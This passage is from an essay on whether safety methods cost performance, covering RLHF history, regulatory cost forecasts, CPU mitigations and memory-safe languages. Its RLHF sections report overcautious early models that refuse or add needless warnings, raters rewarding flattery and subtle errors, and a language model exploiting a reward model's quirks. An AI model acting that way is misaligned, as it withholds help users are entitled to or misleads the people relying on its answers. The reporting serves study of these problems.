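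Still, the pattern in Anthropic's results could explain why an honest researcher would have believed in the alignment tax. A university laboratory that could afford to train only small models would have measured a real loss in performance. Bai and colleagues warned that extrapolating from small models to large ones could lead to the wrong conclusion.

### A negative alignment tax

Some alignment researchers say that RLHF has a *negative alignment tax*, meaning that it makes a model both safer and more capable. They argue that competition pushes developers towards more capable AI whether or not anyone thinks this wise, so a safety method that weakens the product will lose out, and one that doesn't affect performance may be ignored. On this view, the methods most likely to spread are those that even a developer with no interest in safety has to adopt to keep up. Bai and colleagues similarly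 concluded from their results that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment."

People who make this argument use RLHF as an early example, and want researchers to look for better methods with the same commercial appeal. They don't claim that RLHF is good enough to control much more powerful systems.

Christiano agreed that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF for their own reasons, but wrote in January 2023 that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now." Christiano thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other quick fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. A commenter objected that ChatGPT had just become a sensation and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved much since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT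 was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try.

In OpenAI's own comparison, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only imitated written examples. That gap is bigger than "nearly as well" suggests, which supports the commenter on this point. But text-davinci-002 imitated highly rated answers, which is probably a stronger method than imitating written examples, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. The two models may also have differed in other ways. Training on human feedback clearly improved the models, but it is less clear how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

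### Helpfulness paid, but harmlessness had a price

One objection is that RLHF spread because it made models more helpful, so its success is little evidence about whether developers will adopt methods that only make models safer. InstructGPT supports this objection. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and the finished model usually followed instructions even when doing so could lead to harm. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about the same amount when given no such instruction, and much more when asked for toxic text.

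The clearest safety gain was in accuracy. On tasks such as summarizing a document, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Customers would have paid for that improvement even if no one had called it a safety gain.

Anthropic trained its models to be both helpful and harmless, and found that the two goals conflicted. It used one set of conversations to teach the reward model which answers were more helpful. In another set, contractors tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and marked the more harmful of two. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, so answers that were good by one standard tended to be bad by the other. The conflict was weaker in larger models.

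Some of Anthropic's early models were so cautious that they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. Raters who judged helpfulness alone still preferred models trained only to be helpful, and Bai and colleagues expected that caution would continue to reduce performance somewhat. *Llama 2* acknowledges that Meta's safety training also sometimes went too far, making the model decline requests or add too many warnings.

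Divided this way, RLHF looks like two methods, one that improves performance and one that reduces it. If firms adopted only safety methods that improve the product, they would have stopped after training their models to be helpful. Anthropic and Meta used both methods, which counts against the strongest version of the view.

A weaker version of this view still holds. One commenter on Christiano's review thought that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things. When a chatbot insults someone or praises a dictator, users post the reply and newspapers name the company. The company bears much of the loss, so it has good reason to accept a slightly less helpful product. This is an ordinary case of the rule for adoption, with a positive cost and a large s. It gives little reason to expect the same firms to accept a less helpful product to prevent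 harms that fall on strangers and that nobody can trace back to the chatbot.

### Pleasing the raters

RLHF may also reward flattery, because it trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, and people may prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. If so, training on people's preferences makes RLHF profitable but also makes the model less trustworthy, and a company that adopts only profitable methods has no reason to fix this while users enjoy the result. Ouyang and colleagues mention a related conflict between a business that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible and users who would rather leave.

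The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers both describe raters rewarding the wrong thing, though neither reports a test of flattery. OpenAI had told its contractors to value humility and suspected that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

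In a more worrying example from Anthropic, a model asked for the origin of the word "gaol" gave a fluent answer with small mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to catch. Bai and colleagues concluded that once errors become subtle enough, raters stop penalizing them, and that human feedback is then a poor way to train a model to be honest.

They also tested whether a language model could learn to exploit the reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then used one to train a language model and the other to check the scores. For roughly the first 150,000 training samples, the scores from both reward models rose together. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was learning that reward model's quirks instead of improving. This check would miss flattery,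 because if most people like being agreed with, both halves of the data will contain the same bias.

On balance, though, the early evidence was that RLHF made models more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. RLHF also improved the scores of Anthropic's large models on this test. Raters sometimes reward pleasing errors, but their feedback can still make a model much more accurate if it starts out as inaccurate as GPT-3.

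### Did doubts cause the five-year gap?

ChatGPT appeared nearly five and a half years after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. Most of that gap has simpler explanations than a mistaken belief that alignment makes models worse.

The people who knew RLHF best were still willing to use it. OpenAI tried it on language within months, but got poor results because the language models of 2017 were too weak. The company then had to build the tools, learn how to work with contractors and wait for a model worth improving, which arrived with GPT-3 in 2020. Anthropic's results suggest that RLHF would have reduced the abilities of the smaller models available before then. Users might still have preferred the trained versions, as they did with the smallest InstructGPT, but a developer who looked only at test scores would have had a fair reason to wait.

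Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. The Atari and robot experiments showed that a few hours of a person's time could be enough, so this belief may have delayed the first paper more than the product.

The case that adoption was delayed is stronger for other companies between 2020 and 2022. The commenter who credited ChatGPT's success to RLHF also said that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own RLHF training by then, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Rivals could have read the papers on summaries. Google's LaMDA chatbot did learn from human ratings, but Bai and colleagues note that it did so through supervised methods instead of reinforcement learning.

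Distrust of reinforcement learning would explain that choice, and Meta's researchers said they had felt it. Christiano's view that supervised training was good enough at the time would also explain it. Meta's team gave up its doubts during a single project, so the distrust was not hard to overcome once a company had a reason to try the method. After November 2022, every company had one. Doubts about reinforcement learning therefore delayed some of OpenAI's rivals by about two years at most, and the evidence for even that is thin.

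Developers have since moved both toward and away from reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, predicted that people would come to see RLHF as the bridge to further investment in reinforcement learning, including the kind OpenAI used for its reasoning models. Lambert also describes methods that adjust a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. These methods still use the human feedback that customers valued, without the part Meta's researchers had distrusted.

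## How often feared costs turned out to be too high

Google's bounds checks slowed its programs far less than programmers had feared, while the anti-lock brakes of 1975 were roughly as bad as truckers said. A few chosen examples can't show which outcome is more common. Finding out requires comparing many forecasts, written down in advance, with the actual results.

The best collection of forecasts to compare with actual costs comes from government regulation. US agencies have to estimate the cost of a major rule before they issue it, and economists sometimes check later what firms spent. These forecasts mostly cover money, not lost speed or quality. Trained analysts made them, often after hearing objections, so an engineer's private guess about a new method is probably less accurate.

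### Forecasts for 28 rules

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared the forecast and actual costs of 28 rules, most of them about pollution or workplace hazards. The agencies' forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

A year earlier, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) had published a working version of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, which judged the cost estimates for 25 rules one by one. They searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts to suggest rules. They kept a rule if a competent agency had forecast its cost and someone, usually an academic or independent analyst, had later estimated the actual cost in fair detail. Some experts were confident that such evidence existed for rules they recommended, but the economists could not find it.

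They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within the agency's own margin of error or within 25% of its figure.

| | Too high | About right | Too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The abstract of this version gives six totals as too low, but that is the figure for unit costs.

Unit cost, usually the cost per ton of pollution removed, differs from total cost, which can fall below the forecast for bad reasons, such as factories ignoring the rule. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If half of them ignore the rule, the total is $10 million and the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been, even though every factory that complied paid exactly what the agency expected.

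Under a 1976 rule on fumes from coke ovens, industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply, but each unit of reduction cost more than forecast. Of the 12 rules whose total cost was forecast too high, the forecast cost per unit of reduction was also too high for seven, about right for two and too low for three.

Engineers worry about what a method will cost if the firm uses it, and unit cost is a closer measure of that. The two main federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), forecast unit costs that were too high for six rules and too low for six. The overall imbalance toward high forecasts comes from state and foreign agencies, whose forecasts were too high for six of seven rules.

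Agencies also overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that let firms choose how to comply, for example by trading permits to pollute. When Congress limited sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1990, forecasters assumed that the equipment for cleaning the smoke would remove 80–85% of the gas, but it typically removed about 95%. They also assumed that older boilers could burn a mixture with at most 5% low-sulfur coal, but some plants reached 40% after experiments and minor changes.

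Other surveys found a similar or weaker pattern. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarizes a 2005 review by the White House budget office. Of the 40 rules with comparable figures, the cost forecast was too high for 16, too low for 12 and about right for 12. The review took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, so it is only partly independent of their work.

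The vehicle safety rule that put a third brake light on American cars cost about twice the forecast. Harrington and colleagues mention the rule but do not include it in their count.

Cost forecasts by the firms that would have to pay are worse. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that focused on industry's own estimates for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost.

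### Why agencies guess high

New technology is the usual explanation for why costs turn out lower than feared, and it accounts for many cases. Sometimes the improvement is simple. Regulators once set a limit on a chemical in cattle after hearing that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers found ways to avoid this and destroyed only three.

But Harrington and colleagues also found reasons for overestimates that are unrelated to technology. An agency may deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost, because a court can strike down a rule that firms cannot afford. It may also soften a rule at the last minute without revising the estimate. And the firms that will have to pay point out estimates that are much too low, but nobody has much reason to complain about one that is much too high.

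Governments usually make the opposite mistake with their own projects, such as railways and weapons. They underestimate the cost, even though engineers on these projects can also invent ways to lower it. The people making the forecasts often want the project approved. This suggests that a good part of the error, in both overestimates and underestimates, comes from the interests of those who benefit from it.

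Delay also makes the forecasts hard to judge. When an industry protests that a rule would be ruinous, the agency often postpones it, and firms use the time to find a cheaper method. The rule then costs less than forecast, but Harrington and colleagues point out that the cost might have been close to the original forecast if the agency had issued the rule at once. In such a case the fear was correct when it was raised and became outdated later, which fits the view that engineers first have to remove the cost.

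### Usually too high, but perhaps right on average

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that forecasts can be too high most of the time without being biased. Suppose a forecaster expects ten rules to cost 100 each. Nine cost 70 and one costs 370. The average cost is 100, as forecast, but nine of the ten forecasts were too high.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. If two rules were each forecast to cost 100 and actually cost 50 and 150, the forecasts were right on average. But the ratios are 2 and 0.67, and their average of 1.33 makes the forecasts look a third too high.

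Simpson found only 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes with usable figures, and could not reject the possibility that the forecasts were right on average. A test on 18 very different rules could easily miss a substantial bias. Simpson argues more convincingly that the forecasts are often far off, whether or not they are biased.

A firm that refuses every safety method with a forecast cost of 100 will usually turn down one that would have cost less. But it also avoids the one that costs 370, and a small firm that could not survive that bill may be right to refuse.

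### Eight workplace rules

The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, studied fewer rules in more depth. Its 1995 report, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, covers eight OSHA rules, most of them controversial. Harrington and colleagues used several of the same cases.

| Rule and industry studied | Forecast | Outcome |
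|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (plastics makers) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textile mills) | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead, 1978 (smelters that recycle lead) | $150 million of investment | At most about $20 million, with most plants over the limit |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (metal foundries) | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year |
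| Grain dust, 1987 (grain elevators and mills) | $5.9–33.4 million a year | Unknown |
| Power presses, 1988 (manufacturers) | A saving of over $100 million a year | Almost nobody used the new method |
| Window-cleaning and maintenance platforms, 1989 (high-rise buildings) | A saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

In four of the eight cases, the actual cost was far below the forecast, but only some of these cases support the idea that people had overestimated the cost of safety. Textile mills faced foreign competition and were replacing old machinery anyway, and the new machines produced less dust. Lead smelters spent little because they mostly gave workers respirators and better washing facilities instead of cleaning the air. In 1994, lead levels in the air at most of their plants still exceeded even the old limit, which was four times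 as high as the new one.

Foundries found a cheaper method than OSHA had assumed. They switched to resins that contained less formaldehyde, which were already on sale when OSHA made its forecast. OSHA had expected foundries to install better ventilation, and the few that did paid considerably more for it than forecast.

The rule on power presses, by contrast, turned out worse than expected. OSHA allowed manufacturers to replace a hand-operated switch with a sensor that starts the press only when the worker is clear of it. European factories had found this both safer and faster, so it should have spread quickly if profitable safety methods spread by themselves. But OSHA also required an outside organization to certify each system, and fear of lawsuits kept organizations from offering certification.

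### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers at its Louisville plant had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. In April the government cut the limit for the gas in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 50. It then proposed allowing no detectable amount, which meant a limit of roughly 1 or 2 parts per million.

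Manufacturers said they could not meet the proposed limit. According to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects failed predictions by industry, the chemical makers' association had already said that a limit below 50 would mean "liquidation of a major industry." At hearings in June, which Rolman (1974) reported for the Washington Post, a vice president of Tenneco called the proposal "unrealistic and impossible." He thought it would take two to three years and at least $10 million to get down to even five times the proposed level. The industry predicted that 2.2 million jobs would be lost if the production of vinyl chloride goods shut down.

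The Labor Department replied in a draft report that the equipment appeared readily available and that plants could make much progress through better housekeeping and maintenance. It conceded that some marginal firms might need federal loans.

In October 1974 OSHA limited vinyl chloride exposure to an average of 1 part per million over an eight-hour shift. Its own technical consultant also considered the limit infeasible and had advised against it. The consultant's cost estimate of about $1 billion was the most credible available. The industry sued and lost. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* notes that the judges dealt only briefly with whether firms could meet the limit.

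Firms met the vinyl chloride standard within 18 months, at about a quarter of the estimated cost. The Office of Technology Assessment found that they mostly used measures discussed at the hearings, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation, modifying reactors and automating more of the work. The important surprise was an improved "stripping" process, which came onto the market within a year. Stripping removes leftover vinyl chloride from newly made PVC before it can escape into the air. The new process also improved resin production.

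Stripping probably explains only part of the difference. The consultant's $1 billion included the cost of replacing lost production capacity, but plants lost little capacity. The escaping gas was also worth money, and the Tenneco executive said the industry was losing 5% of its product.

The industry had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the consultant's agreement suggests that the fear was at least partly sincere. No plant had yet shown how to reach the limit. OSHA had made no estimate of its own, and the consultant submitted the $1 billion figure after the hearings, when outsiders had little chance to challenge it. The claim about 2.2 million jobs was never tested, because the shutdown it assumed did not happen.

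### Did safer factories produce less?

Half a century earlier, the American Engineering Council's *Safety and production* (1928) compared changes in accident rates with changes in output per hour of work across American industry. It concluded that safety "does not interfere with the orderly processes of manufacture" and that a safe factory was eleven times more likely to be productive than an unsafe one.

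That last figure is a mistake. The committee called a factory "safe" if its accident rate was falling and "productive" if its output per hour was rising. *Safety and Production* gives the ratio of productive to unproductive factories, weighted by employees, as 109 to 1 among safe factories and 10 to 1 among unsafe ones. So about 99% of the safe group was productive, compared with 91% of the unsafe group. The safe group's odds of being productive were about eleven times as high, but its probability was only about 9% higher.

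Even this smaller difference is hard to interpret. The committee admitted it could not be sure its sample was representative, and most of the firms in its largest favorable group were nationally known for good management, which could have improved both safety and output. An insurers' association, which stood to gain from fewer accidents, co-wrote the study. Still, the favorable group had over half a million employees, so the study shows that accidents could fall on a large scale while output rose, though it can't show what any particular safety measure cost.

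### Intel MPX, Meltdown and Spectre

Some protections in computing were as slow as people feared. In 2015 Intel began selling processors with Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), instructions for checking the bounds of pointers in C and C++ programs. Researchers had found such checks slow in software, and the hardware was supposed to make them faster.

Programmers who had expected a large slowdown from Intel MPX, a processor feature for checking memory bounds, were right. *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko et al., 2018) measured an average slowdown of about 50%, and up to fourfold in the worst case. Speed was not the only reason MPX failed. It also missed the use of memory that a program had already released, and some programs would not run correctly with it unless programmers changed them substantially. The GCC compiler dropped support in 2019 and Linux in 2020.

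Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that researchers revealed in January 2018, can let a program read memory it isn't allowed to access. The main fix for Meltdown hides most of the operating system's memory from ordinary programs, so the processor has to switch between two memory maps whenever a program requests something from the operating system. A busy database makes these requests constantly, while a program that mostly calculates rarely makes them.

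The technology site The Register predicted that the Meltdown fix would slow computers by 5–30%, depending on the task and the processor. In February 2018, Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, estimated that it would slow the company's systems by 0.1% to 6%, and by less than 2% after tuning. The Register's prediction was too high for much of Netflix's work, but some other workloads slowed severely. In November, a further Spectre protection in a test version of Linux slowed some programs by as much as 50%. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, objected to turning it on for everyone, and the developers limited it to programs that request it.

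In 2019 Linux added a single setting that turns off most of these protections. Turning them off can be sensible on a machine that runs only programs its owner trusts, because the protections prevent very little harm there. In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed to switch off Spectre protections in the software for computing on Intel's graphics chips, for a performance gain of up to 20%. They judged that protections elsewhere in the system were sufficient.

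### The cases nobody can count

There is a record of MPX because a large company built it into millions of processors. Most slow protections never get beyond a prototype, so a history of the safety methods that became standard will include few of them. People who feared that a method would be too slow will nearly always seem wrong in such a history, because it leaves out most of the methods they were right about.

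The evidence from regulation has a similar gap, because agencies do not issue rules they expect to be ruinous. OSHA considered requiring grain elevators to clean up dust once it was 1/64 inch deep, but decided this was neither technically nor economically feasible and chose 1/8 inch for the most dangerous areas instead. Nobody knows whether the stricter rule would have been ruinous or, like the vinyl chloride rule, less costly than feared.

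If an agency issues only the rules that look affordable, it will tend to pick those whose costs it has underestimated, so studies of issued rules should contain too many underestimates. Overestimates are still more common in these studies, which somewhat strengthens the evidence that fears about cost are exaggerated.

The choice of rules to study can also distort the results. Agencies nearly always overestimated the costs of rules that use economic incentives. These rules were a tiny share of regulation but almost a third of the 25 in the 1999 paper. Harrington and colleagues suggest that economists like to study them and that the data are easier to get. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) found the same problem in 28 later studies of 13 EPA rules. Researchers concentrated on power plants because those plants report detailed figures,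 and only a few of the studies provided evidence about a rule's total cost.

Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the follow-up study, including what data to collect, when they adopt a rule. To find out how often engineers overestimate the cost of safety methods, researchers would have to start earlier, by listing methods as people propose them, including those that firms later reject. They would ask the engineers who would use each method to write down what they expect it to cost, and then pay for a trial of it in real products, whatever the engineers predicted.

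Each method would need two trials. The first, run right away, would show whether the fear was wrong at the time, and the second, a few years later, would show whether engineers had since reduced the performance loss. These trials would be expensive for truck brakes or chemical plants but fairly cheap for software, where researchers can build the same program with and without a protection and run both versions on the same tasks.

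## Which costs are counted: memory-safe programming languages

Running the same program with and without a protection measures how much the protection slows it, but not how long programmers spent writing the program or looking for its bugs. When the programming language itself provides the protection, programmers' time can matter more than the program's speed, and people who disagree about the cost may be counting different things.

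Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on servers for a program and $5 million on the people who write and maintain it. A safer language that makes the program 10% slower adds roughly $100,000 to the server bill. If it also saves 5% of the programmers' time, worth $250,000, the company gains even before counting the attacks it avoids. An engineer who measured only speed would correctly report a 10% slowdown and might advise against the language. The calculation is different for a phone app, because the extra work runs on users' phones and the company still saves programmers' time.

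### Using memory after releasing it

Bounds checks stop a program from reaching outside the block of memory it meant to use, but they don't stop it from using memory it has already released. In C and C++, programmers request memory when they need to store something and release it when they have finished. Suppose a program stores Ann's account at address 1000 and keeps that address in a pointer called `p`. Ann logs out and the program releases the memory, but nobody clears `p`. Bob then logs in, and the program stores his account at address 1000, which is now free. Any code that still uses `p` to reach Ann's account now reads or changes Bob's.

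This error is called a *use-after-free*, and a language with *temporal safety* prevents it. A bounds check would miss it because address 1000 is inside a valid account. An attacker who can trigger the error tries to fill the released memory with their own data.

Java and Go use *garbage collection*, which releases memory automatically so the programmer doesn't have to decide when to do it. The collector periodically follows every pointer the program could still use and releases whatever it doesn't reach. Ann's account would stay in memory as long as `p` pointed to it. The program needs extra memory because objects it can no longer reach take up space until the next collection. Simple collectors also pause the whole program while they work.

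*Reference counting* counts the pointers to each object. The program adds one when it copies a pointer, subtracts one when it discards a pointer, and releases the object when the count reaches zero. This needs little spare memory, but updating the counts takes time while the program runs.

Rust's compiler does most memory-safety checks before the program runs. Every object has one *owner*, and the program releases the object when the part of the code that owns it ends. Other code can *borrow* the object through a reference, but the compiler rejects the program unless it can verify that no reference outlasts the owner. At any one time, it also allows either any number of references that only read the object or a single reference that can change it.

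The finished Rust program does no extra work to enforce these rules. Programmers do the extra work, because they have to arrange their code so that the compiler can verify it, and sometimes have to redesign code that was already correct. Where the rules are too strict, as they can be for objects that point to one another, programmers can use reference counting, which makes the program slower.

### How much memory garbage collection needs

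Many programmers thought garbage collection made programs too slow and used too much memory. Hertz and Berger (2004) described this belief as widespread in *Automatic vs. Explicit Memory Management*. Hertz (2006), in *Quantifying and Improving the Performance of Garbage Collection*, added that people often cited the perceived slowness of garbage collection as a barrier to its adoption.

The belief was hard to test, because Java programs contain no instructions to release memory, so nobody could simply switch the collector off. Hertz and Berger (2005), in *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management*, found a way around this. They ran eight Java programs and recorded when each object went out of use. They then ran the programs again on a simulated processor, which released each object at the recorded time, as a programmer might have done by hand. These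 are the averages for the best of the five collectors they tried:

| Memory used, compared with manual release | Running time, compared with manual release |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times as much | 69% longer |
| 2.5 times | 30% longer |
| 2.9 times | 17% longer |
| 3.6 times | 8% longer |
| 5.1 times | The same |

The belief was correct about memory use, but it was wrong about speed when the computer had enough spare memory. A company could have used garbage collection with almost no loss of speed only if its servers had about five times the memory that its programs needed with manual release. When a computer ran short of memory and had to move data to and from disk, programs with garbage collection ran about ten times slower than those without it.

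The exact multiples may not apply to today's collectors or to large programs. The largest of the eight programs tested needed only about 33 megabytes. Programmers had written all eight for garbage collection and might have designed them differently in C. But the comparison favors manual release in one respect, because the simulated programmer never forgot to release an object, never released one too early and spent no time deciding when to do it.

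C++ programmers could already use reference counting, through *smart pointers* that do the counting for them. Hertz and Berger searched the software site SourceForge for two common kinds of smart pointer and found only two large programs that used them. They inferred that programmers avoided smart pointers because the pointers were inflexible and slowed programs down, but they did not ask the programmers.

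### Is Rust as fast as C?

Rust needs no garbage collector, so it avoids the choice between extra memory and extra time. Its performance is harder to compare with C's, because programs in different languages differ in more than safety. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance*, one of the better-designed studies, compared 12 C programs with hand-written Rust versions on two processors, using LLVM-based compilers for both languages.

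For eight of the 12 programs, at least one Rust version was faster than C or at most 10% slower. The worst result was for selection sort, which took 2.93 times as long in Rust as in C on the AMD processor. Without bounds checks, the Rust version matched C. An unnecessary check had stopped the compiler from handling four elements on each pass through a loop. The researchers wrote an addition to the compiler that checks the positions once, before the loop starts, which eliminated the slowdown. This fits Carruth's account of compilers that nobody had tuned for bounds checks.

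Some of the largest differences had nothing to do with safety. A program that finds the shortest routes through a network took 44% less time in Rust than in C, because the C version wrote every intermediate result to memory and the Rust version wrote only the ones that had changed.

Rust's speed also depended on how the code was written. Matrix multiplication took 86% longer than in C when the Rust code looked up each element by its position, but 5% less time when it stepped through the elements in order, which needs almost no bounds checks. Counting only the best version of each program therefore shows how fast Rust is when written by an expert, who would know to use the second method. A newcomer's program may be slower.

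Less careful translations have varied in speed. In *Translating C To Rust* (2024), people translated eight C programs without being told to make them fast. Five of the Rust programs ran faster than the originals, while the two slowest took about 10% and 40% longer. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), software did most of the translating. The six Rust programs took 1.16 to 2.62 times as long as the C originals, before any attempt to speed them up. A company with a lot of old C code might accept that slowdown to save years of labor.

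### What Google measured in Android

Google introduced Rust into Android for security, but it also unexpectedly saved developers time. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reported that Rust code had over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than C and C++ code. Developers reversed Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent 25% less time in review.

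Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and found it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, or about 5,000 times as high, so "more than 1000x" is conservative.

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but chance can't explain a difference this large. If flaws turn up at random, finding one gives a 95% confidence interval for the expected number that extends up to 5.6. Even at 5.6, the ratio of the two rates would be about 900.

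A more serious problem is that people have searched Android's C and C++ code for many years, while much of the Rust is recent and may contain flaws that nobody has found yet. But the Rust would need a great many undiscovered flaws to be as flawed as C. About 4% of it, or 200,000 lines, is in blocks marked *unsafe*, where programmers can do some things that the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware directly. If those lines were as flawed as C, they would contain about 200 flaws, of which Google would have found only one.

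The figure for reversed changes, or *rollbacks*, covers medium and large changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom work in both languages. Google compared changes of similar size for both rollbacks and review time. It also found that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions during review. Rust's advantage in review time grew between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's growing experience.

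But nobody assigned developers or tasks to the two languages at random. Teams may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and keep C++ for changes to old code that much of the system depends on, where a mistake is more likely to break something. The first developers to use Rust may also have been unusually careful. Google could have tested this by comparing the same person's work in both languages, but it reports no such comparison.

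The review figure also leaves out the time spent writing code, where Rust should add the most work, and Google gives no figures for that time. A programmer may spend an afternoon getting a change to compile before review begins, which leaves the reviewer less to look for. The 25% could therefore be a real saving, or partly work moved from the reviewer to the author. The lower rollback rate is better evidence of a saving, because a rollback takes up the time of many people besides the author.

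Google chose Rust for Android to improve security and measured most of the savings afterwards, so Android is also a counterexample to the view that firms adopt only profitable safety methods. The savings may still have helped Rust to spread. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deleted lines.

### Why old C++ code is still a problem

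Google can write new programs in Rust, but it also has about a billion lines of C++. Bounds checks slowed that code by only 0.3%. Yasuda explained in 2025 why temporal safety would have a higher overhead.

A bounds check only compares a position with a stored length, but an ordinary pointer carries no record of whether its object still exists. The program must either keep and update such records as it runs or hold on to released memory until reusing it is safe. Yasuda said that these methods had much less overhead than before but were "still n times more expensive" than bounds checks, without giving a value for n.

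Rust's method would avoid the added running time, but it requires information that C++ code lacks. When a C++ function returns a pointer, the code usually doesn't specify how long the pointer will remain valid. C++ programs also commonly keep several pointers that can all change the same object, which Rust forbids. Programmers would have to redesign much of the code as well as annotate it. Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) concluded that there was "no realistic path" for C++ to become rigorously memory-safe.

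Google has settled for catching the simpler errors. Its engineers labelled functions in widely used libraries to state, for example, that a result is valid only while the input still exists. The compiler can then spot code that breaks this condition. Google fixed roughly 1,000 existing errors and made the compiler reject new ones. These checks don't slow the finished programs, but Yasuda reported that they would have prevented only about 17% of the use-after-free errors Google detected in its live services.

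Another approach is to leave the errors in place and limit what an attacker can do with them. In *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, Erlingsson (2025) expects rewriting the foundations of server software to take a decade or more, and recommends four protections for the meantime. One restricts calls made through a pointer to functions of the expected type, so an attacker who overwrites the pointer can redirect the call to only a few functions.

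All four have low overhead, so running time alone does not explain why they are rare. Each already runs in some widely used products, but Erlingsson says that most software does not use them, especially in combination, because they take security expertise and investment that most software makers lack.

### Moving the cost into the chip

Processors can also catch these errors in existing C and C++ code. In September 2025, Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* described a protection that is on by default in every iPhone 17 model and the iPhone Air. When a program requests memory, the system gives that memory a secret tag and puts the same tag in the pointer to it. The processor compares the tags each time the program uses the pointer and blocks the access if they differ.

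In the earlier example, Ann's account and `p` might both have tag 5. When the system reuses the memory for Bob, it changes the memory's tag, say to 9. The processor then blocks any attempt to use `p`, and the system can stop the program. Neighboring pieces of memory have different tags, so the processor also catches a program that runs past the end of one piece into the next, but it misses an overflow that stays within a single piece.

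The chip designer Arm published the basic method of memory tagging in 2019. The method has a faster mode that reports errors slightly late, but Apple rejected that mode because an attacker could use the delay. Immediate checking puts a heavy load on the processor, so Apple reduced the number of checks. Its software separates different types of data in memory, and the processor checks tags only on the smaller pieces that this separation can't protect. Apple also gave up chip area, processor speed and memory to support the tags.

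Apple says the result has "minimal performance impact" but gives no figure, and it has an interest in saying so. Its evidence on security is more specific. Apple's own attack team tried to adapt real attacks from earlier years to the new system and could not rebuild any of them.

Tagging lets a company protect old code without rewriting it, so chip designers and phone buyers bear much of the cost instead of programmers. It doesn't remove the bugs, though, and a program that hits one still crashes. It also requires new hardware, which for Apple devices means an A19 or M5 processor or later, according to Apple's security guide. On those devices, Apple protects the core of the operating system and over 70 other system processes, but the makers of other apps have to turn the protection on themselves. Google had offered tagging on Android a year earlier, but only to users who joined a program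 for people at high risk.

### Government pressure

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began urging software makers to move away from C and C++ in November 2022, but it still repeated the old belief that safety slows programs down. Its updated guidance, *Software Memory Safety* (2023), warned that checking array bounds brought "considerable performance overhead" and that programmers would be less efficient while learning a new language. The agency's main argument was the harm caused by memory errors, and it cited Microsoft's finding that they had caused 70% of the company's security flaws from 2006 to 2018.

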